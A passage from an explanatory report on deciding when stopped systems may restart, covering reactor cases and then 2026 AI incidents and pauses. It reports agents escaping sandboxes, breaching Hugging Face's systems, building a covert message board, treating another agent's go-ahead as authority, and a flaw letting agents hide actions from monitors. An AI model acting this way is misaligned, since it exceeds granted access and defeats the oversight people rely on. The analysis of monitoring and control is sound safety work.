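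A regulator can make the opposite mistake and keep a system shut down too long. If its only duty is to prevent accidents, it may ignore the harm a long shutdown does to people who depend on the service, even when that harm has come to outweigh the risk of restarting.

Individuals can also suffer for a delay. Japan's financial regulator penalized the Tokyo exchange partly for being unable to reopen, and the exchange's president resigned. Competition adds to the pressure when customers can switch, as they can between stock exchanges and between AI developers. In a nuclear reactor, a short delay can also become much longer for physical reasons.

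### Xenon

A running reactor produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a strong absorber of neutrons. During operation, neutrons destroy much of the xenon. After a trip they no longer do so, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps turning into xenon. Half of the iodine decays every 6.6 hours and half of the xenon every 9.1 hours, so the amount of xenon rises before it falls. Relative to its level at the moment of the trip, it is:

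X(t) = 0.5^(t/9.1) + 3.64 × R × (0.5^(t/9.1) − 0.5^(t/6.6))

Here t is the number of hours since the trip, and R is the number of iodine atoms in the fuel for each xenon atom when the reactor tripped. The first term is the original xenon that remains, and the second is what the iodine has added. With R = 3, a plausible value for a large power reactor, the level changes as follows:

| Hours since the trip | Xenon compared with its level at the trip |
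|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 1.49 |
| 18 | 1.38 |
| 24 | 1.04 |

Operators can compensate for extra xenon by pulling the control rods further out, but only up to a limit. Suppose that limit is 1.4 times the original xenon level in this reactor. Operators must then either restart within about two hours of the trip or wait until about 17.5 hours after it. A post-trip review that takes three hours instead of two delays the restart by more than 15 hours and costs over $550,000 in sales at the prices above. Reviewers who have almost finished as the two hours run out therefore have a strong reason to say the cause is clear.

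After those two hours, the pressure disappears for a while. The reactor cannot run for another 14 hours, so staff can investigate during that time without losing production. The eight-hour limit in Doherty's petition would have expired at the peak in this example. The effect also varies between reactors. One with fresh fuel usually has more in reserve and may be able to restart at any time, while one near the end of its fuel cycle has less.

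### The reactor Parliament restarted

In December 2007, Canada's Parliament passed a law allowing a reactor to run even though the regulator had not approved its restart. The National Research Universal (NRU) reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, had run since 1957 and belonged to a government-owned company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The reactor made radioactive isotopes that doctors use to diagnose and treat cancer and heart disease. Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, said it supplied more than half of the world's isotopes of this kind (House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources, *RNNR Committee Meeting*, 2008).

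The long shutdown began with planned maintenance, not an automatic trip. *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's review by an outside team, recounts its history. The commission, which regulates Canadian reactors, had renewed the NRU's license in 2006 on the understanding that AECL had completed seven safety upgrades. One was an earthquake-resistant emergency power system that was supposed to supply two of the reactor's cooling pumps. On November 5, 2007, an inspector read in an operating manual that these pumps were not connected to it. AECL confirmed this two days later.

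The NRU reactor tripped on November 16. AECL restarted it the same day, with the pumps still unconnected, after an evaluation found it safe to run. AECL had borrowed the evaluation procedure from the operator of a power reactor and had never formally approved it for the NRU. The commission's staff thought the reactor no longer matched the basis for its license but let it restart.

Two days later, AECL shut the reactor down for four days of maintenance, and the staff recommended that it not restart. They were working on a strongly worded letter but never sent it, because AECL agreed on November 22 to keep the reactor shut down. The missing connection therefore prevented a restart after routine maintenance, even though the reactor had restarted after the trip with the same connection missing.

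AECL could connect both pumps, or connect one and ask for permission to run that way for a limited time. It switched between these plans whenever one seemed quicker. It submitted a safety case for one pump at the end of November, dropped that plan on December 2, and returned to it on December 7. The commission's staff considered the case incomplete, and only the commission's members, not its staff, could amend the license.

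On Saturday, December 8, Lunn telephoned the commission's president, Linda Keen, about holding a hearing. According to the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), she told him she was waiting for AECL's application and could then hold an expedited hearing. The next day, AECL promised the missing information by December 13. Without waiting for it, the cabinet prepared a directive telling the commission to take into account the health of patients who depended on isotopes. Keen received the directive at 11 a.m. on December 11, and the government introduced its bill that afternoon. The House of Commons passed the bill the same day, and the Senate passed it on December 12.

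The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (2007) let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the license conditions on the pumps, but only if AECL was "satisfied that it is safe to do so". The commission kept its other powers. AECL finished connecting one pump on December 14, restarted the reactor on December 16, and resumed isotope production on December 18 (AECL, 2008).

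On December 27, Lunn wrote to Keen that he was considering removing her as president. She replied on January 8 and asked for an independent review of her performance. The cabinet dismissed her as president on January 15, the night before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee, saying she had not taken the initiative to resolve the crisis in time. Michael Binder, a senior civil servant, replaced her (Physics World, 2008). She challenged the dismissal in court and lost in April 2009.

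### Was Parliament right?

The government's best argument was that waiting was also dangerous. In the House of Commons (2007) debate, the health minister, Tony Clement, cited Canadian Medical Association figures that 30,000 patients a week in Canada and 400,000 in the United States needed nuclear scans. Hospitals were reserving their supplies for emergencies and a few other operations. Lunn later told the committee that by December 8 patients had lost only diagnostic procedures, but they would soon lose urgent ones and some would die.

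The size of the harm is uncertain. Clement said losing two or three days' production would affect about 210,000 procedures worldwide, but Lunn's figure of 25,000 procedures a day implies at most 75,000 over the same period. The effect varied by province, and Alberta had largely escaped it. One member of Parliament told the committee that suppliers in other countries had begun raising production in late November.

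AECL's estimates of the nuclear risk favored a restart. Its chief nuclear officer, Brian McGee, told the House of Commons that the accident would be expected about once in 50,000 years with one pump connected and about once in 500,000 years with both. Over the 120 days the law allowed, the chance of an accident would be about 1 in 150,000 with one pump and 1 in 1.5 million with two. He added that even in the worst case, radiation doses would stay within recognized guidelines. Lunn's independent experts told him that one connected pump would make the reactor safer than it had ever been, and an official from the commission agreed that it would be safer than before.

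Keen also had a strong case. Her legal advice was that the commission's mandate did not include isotope supply, and she argued that the cabinet's directive confirmed this by adding a new factor. She testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources (*Evidence*, 2008) that AECL had told the commission at least three times that the emergency power system was in place. If a company could leave a promised upgrade unfinished and then plead an emergency it had helped to create, companies would take later license conditions less seriously. AECL denied breaking its license and said its annual safety reports had shown that the work was incomplete.

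Keen put the chance of fuel failure with neither pump connected at 1 in 1,000. AECL replied that this was the yearly chance of a severe earthquake. For the fuel to fail, the power grid, diesel generators and batteries would also all have to fail, and the operators would have to do nothing for about an hour. That correction is fair, but the failures are not independent, because one earthquake could knock out all three power supplies. This is why the commission wanted a supply built to survive an earthquake. The review found that the commission had not approved AECL's risk analysis and that the two sides could not readily agree on how much risk the missing connection added.

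On this evidence, running for 120 days with one pump connected seems to have been a reasonable risk. It is less clear whether doing so required a law. AECL did not finish connecting the pump until December 14, a day after it had promised the commission its missing information. The law therefore saved only the time the commission would have taken to review the case and hold a hearing. McGee had understood that a hearing would probably not take place in December, but Keen had offered to speed it up.

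The dismissal is harder to defend. Lunn argued that he was judging Keen as a manager who had failed to bring an urgent matter to a hearing. But Keen told the committee that colleagues at other public bodies were now calling her from home instead of their offices. Canada's auditor general, Sheila Fraser, said it was at least unclear how the government should deal with independent regulators.

### Davis-Besse

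At Davis-Besse, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether a running reactor should stop for an inspection. In August 2001, the NRC warned reactor owners that cracks could form in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of a reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The NRC wanted owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect the nozzles by December 31, unless they could justify a later date.

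Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, first wanted to run until March 31, 2002. It told the NRC that an early shutdown could be costly and could cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but on November 29 the responsible director accepted a compromise that let the reactor run until February 16 with some extra precautions.

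After the shutdown, inspectors found cracked nozzles. They also found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was about 6 inches (15 centimeters) thick.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the owner's costs had largely driven the delay. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down, although it could legally act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

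The agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected most of these findings on behalf of the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that the nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern before February 16, and the inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corroded lid. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by what inspectors found later.

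He was right that the staff should not be blamed for failing to predict the corrosion, but an inspection is useful partly because it can find things nobody predicted. The staff had estimated the risk from cracks during 47 more days of operation, but they could not account for damage they had never considered. Their success in predicting the cracks therefore does not show that the delay was safe. The corrosion also does not prove that they gave in to financial pressure, because an agency that ignored costs could have made the same estimate.

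The conditions for restarting were much stricter. Inspectors were still closing items on a restart checklist in December 2003, 22 months after the shutdown (NRC, 2003). One item covered acid in systems outside the containment building, and another was a review of the owner's restart plan. Before the shutdown, the NRC had asked whether one known problem was tolerable for a few more weeks, but after the damage was found, it wanted to know what else the owner might have missed.

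### Pressure before a trip

An owner can avoid arguments about restarting by making trips less likely. On the power press, for example, a light curtain 14 inches from the die gave the slide about 0.22 seconds to stop. If a manager raised the brake monitor's limit to 0.25 seconds, the press could keep running as its brake wore past the old limit, and nobody would have to approve a restart. But a hand moving at the assumed speed covers 15.75 inches in 0.25 seconds, so it could reach the die before the slide stopped.

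Some changes reduce trips without being dangerous. Network Rail, for example, openly adjusted its equipment at station buffers as part of an industry program to reduce needless stops. The driver at Purley, by contrast, pressed his override button because he expected a false trip, and nobody checked whether he was right.

Some evidence suggests that pressure leads people to report fewer faults. British train drivers correctly reported only about a third of automatic brake applications, each of which meant paperwork and possible discipline. At Chalk River, one AECL manual listed the pumps' emergency power connection as available in August 2005, although nobody had made it, and staff did not record the discrepancy as a fault. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, AECL had not installed the equipment the connection needed because the reactor's managers did not think the license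 required it. By 2007, the company's system for tracking its commitments did not cover the connection either.

In June 2006, an internal AECL report warned that the company did not consistently give enough priority to complying with regulations on time. AECL did not open a corrective action in response. Production pressure may have contributed, but the outside review blamed informality at both AECL and the regulator, where decisions relied on individual experts instead of set procedures. The case is better evidence of weak tracking than of deliberate concealment.

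### What protects a restart decision

Criteria written in advance help because people agree on them before anyone is losing money. They can speed up a restart as well as prevent one. Neither Atomic Energy of Canada Limited nor the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission had an established process for deciding whether the NRU reactor could run with part of its safety equipment missing. The commission's outside reviewers recommended creating one, and wanted senior staff to have the power to amend licenses.

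A date alone is a weak criterion. NRC staff chose December 31 for the nozzle inspections because it gave plants five months to prepare, and they could not explain why January 1 would be more dangerous. Criteria should include the evidence that would justify an extension. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* found that the NRC had no plans to improve how it decided whether to shut a plant down. The GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for these decisions and stood by that recommendation when the NRC disagreed.

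An approver without production targets is less likely to count the owner's losses as a reason to restart. But formal independence may not be enough. One of the NRC's goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on owners, although Meserve said that safety always came first. In Canada, the same minister was responsible for both AECL and its regulator, and Keen had repeatedly warned ministers that this caused problems. She later said that losing in court had made it clear that she served "at pleasure", meaning that the government could remove her as president without proving misconduct.

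An independent approver also needs a way to consider how a continued shutdown harms users. At Chalk River, the health ministry could have presented evidence about patients at a public hearing, and the commission could have weighed it against the risk of an accident, without considering AECL's lost sales. The commission would have needed a clear mandate to do this before the dispute began, because a directive issued during a dispute looks like an instruction to reach a particular result.

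Published reasons let readers check a decision and see who made it. Because the Canadian regulator never sent its letter, both sides could later say that AECL had kept the reactor shut voluntarily, although Keen had told a public meeting that the commission would otherwise have ordered it. A later report by a House of Commons committee stated that the commission had shut the reactor down. The NRC published the full basis for its Davis-Besse decision in December 2002, a year after making the decision and months after the damage was discovered. By then, readers could not easily tell which arguments had persuaded the staff at the time. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented the basis sooner.

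Spare capacity reduces the harm done by waiting to restart. In 1996, AECL began a project to build two reactors to replace the NRU in making isotopes. It planned to have them in production by the end of 2000, but neither was in service when the NRU shut down in 2007. With even one of them running, the commission could have taken another few weeks over the pumps while most patients still had their scans. Spare capacity is expensive, and an owner has little reason to pay for it if an outage mostly hurts other people.

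### Do strict restart rules discourage stopping?

People may hesitate to stop if restarting is slow and difficult. In the press example, a needless stop cost $50 and an injury cost $500,000, so it was worth stopping whenever the chance of injury was above 1 in 10,000. If every restart also required a $5,000 investigation, an operator who weighed the costs would stop only when the chance was above about 1 in 100.

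At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a shutdown for inspection and refueling turned into an outage of more than two years. An owner who suspected hidden damage might conclude from this that it was better not to look. But a lenient restart rule would not have repaired the reactor's damaged lid, and continued operation would have exposed more people to the risk of an accident.

The strict rule doesn't have to delay every restart equally. Suppose that 95 percent of the press's stops have an obvious, harmless cause that someone can confirm for $50, and only the rest need the $5,000 investigation. The average cost falls to about $300, and stopping is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 1,700. Salem's later procedure similarly distinguished trips that staff clearly understood from those they could not explain.

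An operator who presses a stop button in good faith should not face discipline for the lost production, even if the investigation finds nothing. Automatic trips need a different safeguard because people can change their settings. Where restart rules are strict, someone other than the production manager should therefore have to approve any change to the trip limits and any use of a bypass.

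## How do AI systems that have stopped get running again today?

When an AI system stops partway through a task, the person who set the task usually decides whether it may continue. When a company halts the training of a new model, the company usually decides when to resume, based mostly on its own tests. In one exception, reported in *AI 173*, the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and said it could return once the company had fixed a weakness. OpenAI has described several of its own halts in detail, and much of the evidence therefore comes from the company that made the decisions.

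### A system that stops and asks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code, run it, read the result and choose its next step without a person guiding it. It usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach. When the sandbox blocks something the agent needs, the simplest response is to stop and hand the task back to the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models did this. The user could then change or drop the task, or allow the blocked action.

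The user is a sensible person to ask, because they know what the task was for. But asking the user works only if the agent stops. In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it often kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only on an internal chat channel, while the benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and posted the results publicly.

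OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of what an agent does after an automatic reviewer blocks one of its actions. The agent can end the task, look for a safer method, try a similar command again, or look for a way around the reviewer. Trying again or going around the reviewer counts as a failure, so a single block works like a lockout. OpenAI says that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, never tried to get around the reviewer.

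In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation and placed decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none. The strength of the evidence from Astra's result depends on the number of runs. If there were 100, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 percent, by the same rule of thumb as for Salem's breakers.

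An agent that has stopped may also restart on permission from something that has no authority to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environments during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they had improvised a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held back because the action it was considering seemed unauthorized. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. The driver at Purley made a similar mistake when he took another train's green signal for his own.

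OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions. It is also expanding training that rewards them for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The July evaluation suggests that this could help. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. If the agents had handed back the tasks they could not solve, they would have had much less reason to look for answers in other people's systems.

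### When a monitor pauses a session

After the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused internal access to it and built a monitor that follows a whole session. Checking one action at a time had not been enough because the model could get around a block through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

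OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for Astra's customers. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. When other software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. A developer could presumably write that software to resubmit the task automatically, restarting the agent without anyone checking why it stopped.

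Users can immediately recognize some false alarms, such as when the monitor flags something they asked for. But they want the task finished and may not see what the agent has done to somebody else's system. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If most interruptions are needless, users may start approving restarts without reading why the agent stopped, much as the rail industry feared that drivers would dismiss TPWS stops.

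Restoring access to the long-running model was a larger decision. OpenAI first replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

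The replays were an imperfect test because the model's behavior is partly random, so it did not necessarily attempt the same thing again. A replay without trouble could mean that the safeguards were good or that nothing had challenged them. The severity ratings are also open to dispute. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end in its part of the system. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI may have been right that the damage would have been minor, but rating severity by outcome makes safeguards look better than they are when luck prevents the harm.

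OpenAI designed this test, ran it and judged the result. A power station's managers have a similar role after an ordinary reactor trip, but their regulator has told them what a post-trip review should cover.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI has a rule for its own research about when staff should stop an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern.

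If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI later specified that the 30 minutes start when the staff get the page.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. Staff do not have to show that anything has gone wrong, and an alert they can't explain leads to a pause. Suppose that 100 alerts arrive, of which 10 are genuine and 90 false, and that staff can settle most of them in half an hour (the figures are invented):

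| What staff can show in 30 minutes | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Under OpenAI's rule | If staff had to prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert is false | 0 | 70 | Continue | Continue |
| The alert is genuine | 6 | 0 | Pause | Pause |
| Neither | 4 | 20 | Pause | Continue |

The burden of proof affects only the 24 unclear cases. If staff had to prove danger before pausing anything, the four dangerous cases among them would keep running. OpenAI's rule stops those four but also causes 20 needless pauses, so on these figures it is worthwhile if one missed case does more harm than five needless pauses.

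Under this rule, unlike on the power press, the activity continues while staff investigate. If both half hours are used in full, an hour could pass between the monitor's first flag and a pause. The long-running model took about that long to find a way past its sandbox. But the July incident developed over days, and OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By that estimate, a one-hour delay would still have allowed a pause before the breach. The company says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

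A deadline can also rush the people doing the checking. Reactor staff may want to say the cause is clear before xenon buildup delays their restart, and a researcher who wants a run to continue has a similar reason to settle on an innocent explanation. It probably helps that the safety and security teams are paged too, since they should have less to lose from a pause.

Some of the evidence staff examine may be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work by Anthropic scientists, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI's Jakob Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Staff who clear an alert because the reasoning looks innocent are relying on that training to have worked.

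The rule also depends on where the monitor runs. It did not run on the evaluations that led to the July incident. By August 18, OpenAI required it for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that used tools and involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

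Neither of OpenAI's August posts explains what must happen before staff restart an activity they have paused under the rule. In the second post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it" but does not give them. If the burden of proof stays on those who want to continue, the activity remains paused until somebody shows that the alert was false or fixes the problem. If the burden shifts to those who want to keep the activity paused, staff could restart it on the same inconclusive evidence that made them pause it.

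### The restart before the July breach

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face after staff had restarted evaluations without understanding an earlier problem. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage in a service that supplied software packages to the agents' sandboxes. The outage was a breakdown rather than an automatic protective shutdown. The next day, staff opened a security incident. They blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations.

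The agents had been using this service as their message board and as a route to the internet. The rebuild happened to clear the message board, but the people leading the response did not understand what it was or why it mattered. In late May, another team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access. By July 8, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alert that exposed it until July 19.

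This resembles the February 22 shutdown at Salem, where staff had a correct but incomplete explanation. OpenAI's staff knew that the service had weaknesses and repaired some of them. To realize that the agents would look for others, they needed to know what the agents had been doing with the service, and another team had some of that information.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI then halted much more of its research and brought it back in stages:

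| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions |
| Following weeks | Resumed research one workload at a time, and paused some RL training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Placed extra restrictions on Astra |
| August 28 | Restarted a large RL run that it had held back |
| September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access, which led to another pause |
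| October 1 | Resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models |
| October 23 | Disclosed the October 1 restart |

On July 20, OpenAI determined that its agents were connected to the breach. It paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code. It then examined each workload (a training run, evaluation or similar job) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. As of August 18, a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still paused. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) priority in the move to the new environments.

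Sorting the work this way means harmless jobs don't have to wait for dangerous ones. But jobs that are safe on their own can be unsafe when they run together. In July, agents working on separate tasks helped one another through a shared service. OpenAI addressed part of this by removing potentially vulnerable shared services and isolating workloads more strictly.

The two-week pause applied to RL training on the latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them as an intruder would, and extended its monitoring. The August 18 post explains why the company paused but does not identify who decided that two weeks was enough.

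Computers reserved for a paused model can do other work, whereas a paused reactor produces nothing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the August 7 restrictions, the computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by roughly 2 percent. For every 100 units that Astra-class work had been using, it lost 59.2 and other models gained about 50.3. Since that gain was a 17.2 percent increase, other models had been using about 293 units, and the total fell from about 393 units to 384.

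This probably reduces the pressure to restart a particular model, since little equipment stands idle. But pausing one model may also hardly reduce total training. Whether the pause makes anyone safer depends on how dangerous the other models are and how well their environments contain them.

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It said on August 18 that it would first do smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behavior, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This was a staged restart, in which evidence from small runs would determine whether a large one could go ahead. The run was still on hold on August 26 and restarted on August 28. OpenAI announced the restart on September 1 and said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It published test results for Astra in the same post but did not say which results had settled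 the decision. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

### The September pause

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The incident may have been unrelated to that run, but stronger network isolation was among the protections OpenAI had introduced over the summer.

Reports disagree about when OpenAI's training pause began. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives September 20, citing OpenAI's incident report. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, gives September 2. OpenAI has said training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, which fits September 20.

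The pause became public on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of separate incidents on government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. The condition does not specify the safeguards or the evidence that would show they worked, and it leaves the judgment to OpenAI. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training continues. The company resumed training three days later.

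According to TechSpot, a kill switch had also failed. If so, OpenAI had the same problem as Salem, because it needed to fix its means of stopping a model as well as close the gap the model had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted.

The main evidence for the restart came from a search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to test the boundaries of environments cut off from the internet. The testing agents found software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses or restricted the network around them, and reported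 the software flaws to the programs' maintainers.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. The restart relied on detecting an escape in time as well as preventing one.

A long list of repaired faults does not by itself show how many remain. One way to estimate the number is to have two teams search separately and compare what they find:

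Estimated total = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) ÷ faults found by both

Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 25. The teams have found 23 different faults, so about two remain. If only five faults appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 60, and the teams have found 30 of them. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Copies of one model probably miss the same faults, which would make the estimate too low.

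A test that justified one restart of AI training may not justify a later one, because the next model may be better at finding faults in the environment than the models that tested it. Repairing the breakers at Salem did not involve this difficulty, because the reactor was not becoming more capable.

OpenAI did not disclose the October restart for 22 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it on October 23, when training had been running for twice as long as the pause had lasted. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' earlier activity, and had by then told more than 100 organizations about incidents of unauthorized activity. Restarting during an inquiry can be reasonable, as it was for the 737 MAX, whose regulator had published the work each aircraft needed before it flew. OpenAI published its account only after restarting, so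 outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand.

### What outsiders examined

Several outside organizations investigated the July incident. OpenAI (2026) said that external advisors were taking part in its review and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done in the networks of OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report on August 26.

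These inquiries examined what the agents had done and why. Their findings could inform a restart, but the decision to resume training depends on whether the new protections work, which the inquiries did not address. The large run restarted two days after the reports came out.

METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses on October 22, the day before OpenAI disclosed its second restart. Their findings came from a pilot review carried out earlier in 2026, not from a check of the October 1 decision. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, the protections on models already in use. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

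The finding still matters for the restart, because a monitor that misses hundreds of actions would undermine a plan that relies on detection. Like the light curtain on the power press, an AI monitor needs to be checked, because a lack of alerts can mean either that nothing has happened or that the monitor has missed something.

### Anthropic's pauses

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said its guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had paused some of its training too. Anthropic's August 31 post said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several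 weeks. Like OpenAI, which sorted its workloads, Anthropic stopped the work that seemed most dangerous and left the rest running.

The pauses that Anthropic announced on November 30 were different because no incident had prompted them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company would use the time for staffing and technical changes, including moving technical employees to safety and security projects and setting up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

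UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic would extend the delay beyond the January date if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This condition is better than a date alone because it allows for the work taking longer, but "satisfied" is a loose standard, and Anthropic applies it to itself. Amodei also said that the pause had let the company find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but that figure doesn't show how much work is left.

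Anthropic had agreed in October to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices. METR may produce evidence that bears on the January decision, but the agreement to evaluate Anthropic does not give it the power to keep training stopped. Anthropic also has investors to consider, having first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and Amodei called the delays in launching its models costly. In his essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely.

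Anthropic also introduced a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. According to UNN, Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

Any delay slows that cycle a little, whatever happens during it. But a waiting period is useful as a safety check only if people learn something during it. The 14 days could serve this purpose, as a trading halt does, if staff used them to test the new model and extended the wait after a bad result.

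## What do laws and company policies say about restarting AI?

AI companies have mostly set their own conditions for resuming work because the law rarely sets any. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found seven with binding requirements for stopping. He reports that none of the forty specifies who may authorize a return to service or what evidence is needed. The US government forced two Anthropic models out of service in June 2026 and controlled their return, but it did not publish a standard for that return.

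### Seven laws with binding stopping rules

Perez asked what each instrument allows to be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. He counted a provision if it let a public authority order a stop, required a private party to carry one out, or required developers to include a way to stop the system.

The last column below is an inference from the duties each law imposes, because none of the seven states a full rule for resuming.

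| Law | Main power or duty to stop | What it implies about resuming |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Organizations suspend their own use; regulators can order a system or model off the market | The system must comply, or no longer present the risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central agencies can request an emergency shutdown to protect life | Nothing |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A minister can order a company to cease or correct a violation | The missing safety measures must be in place |
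| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Companies or agencies can suspend a system after a serious incident | The suspension is temporary, and an agency may require a reassessment |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider must make corrections |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers limit or stop a service facing a major security threat | The provider must store the relevant records |
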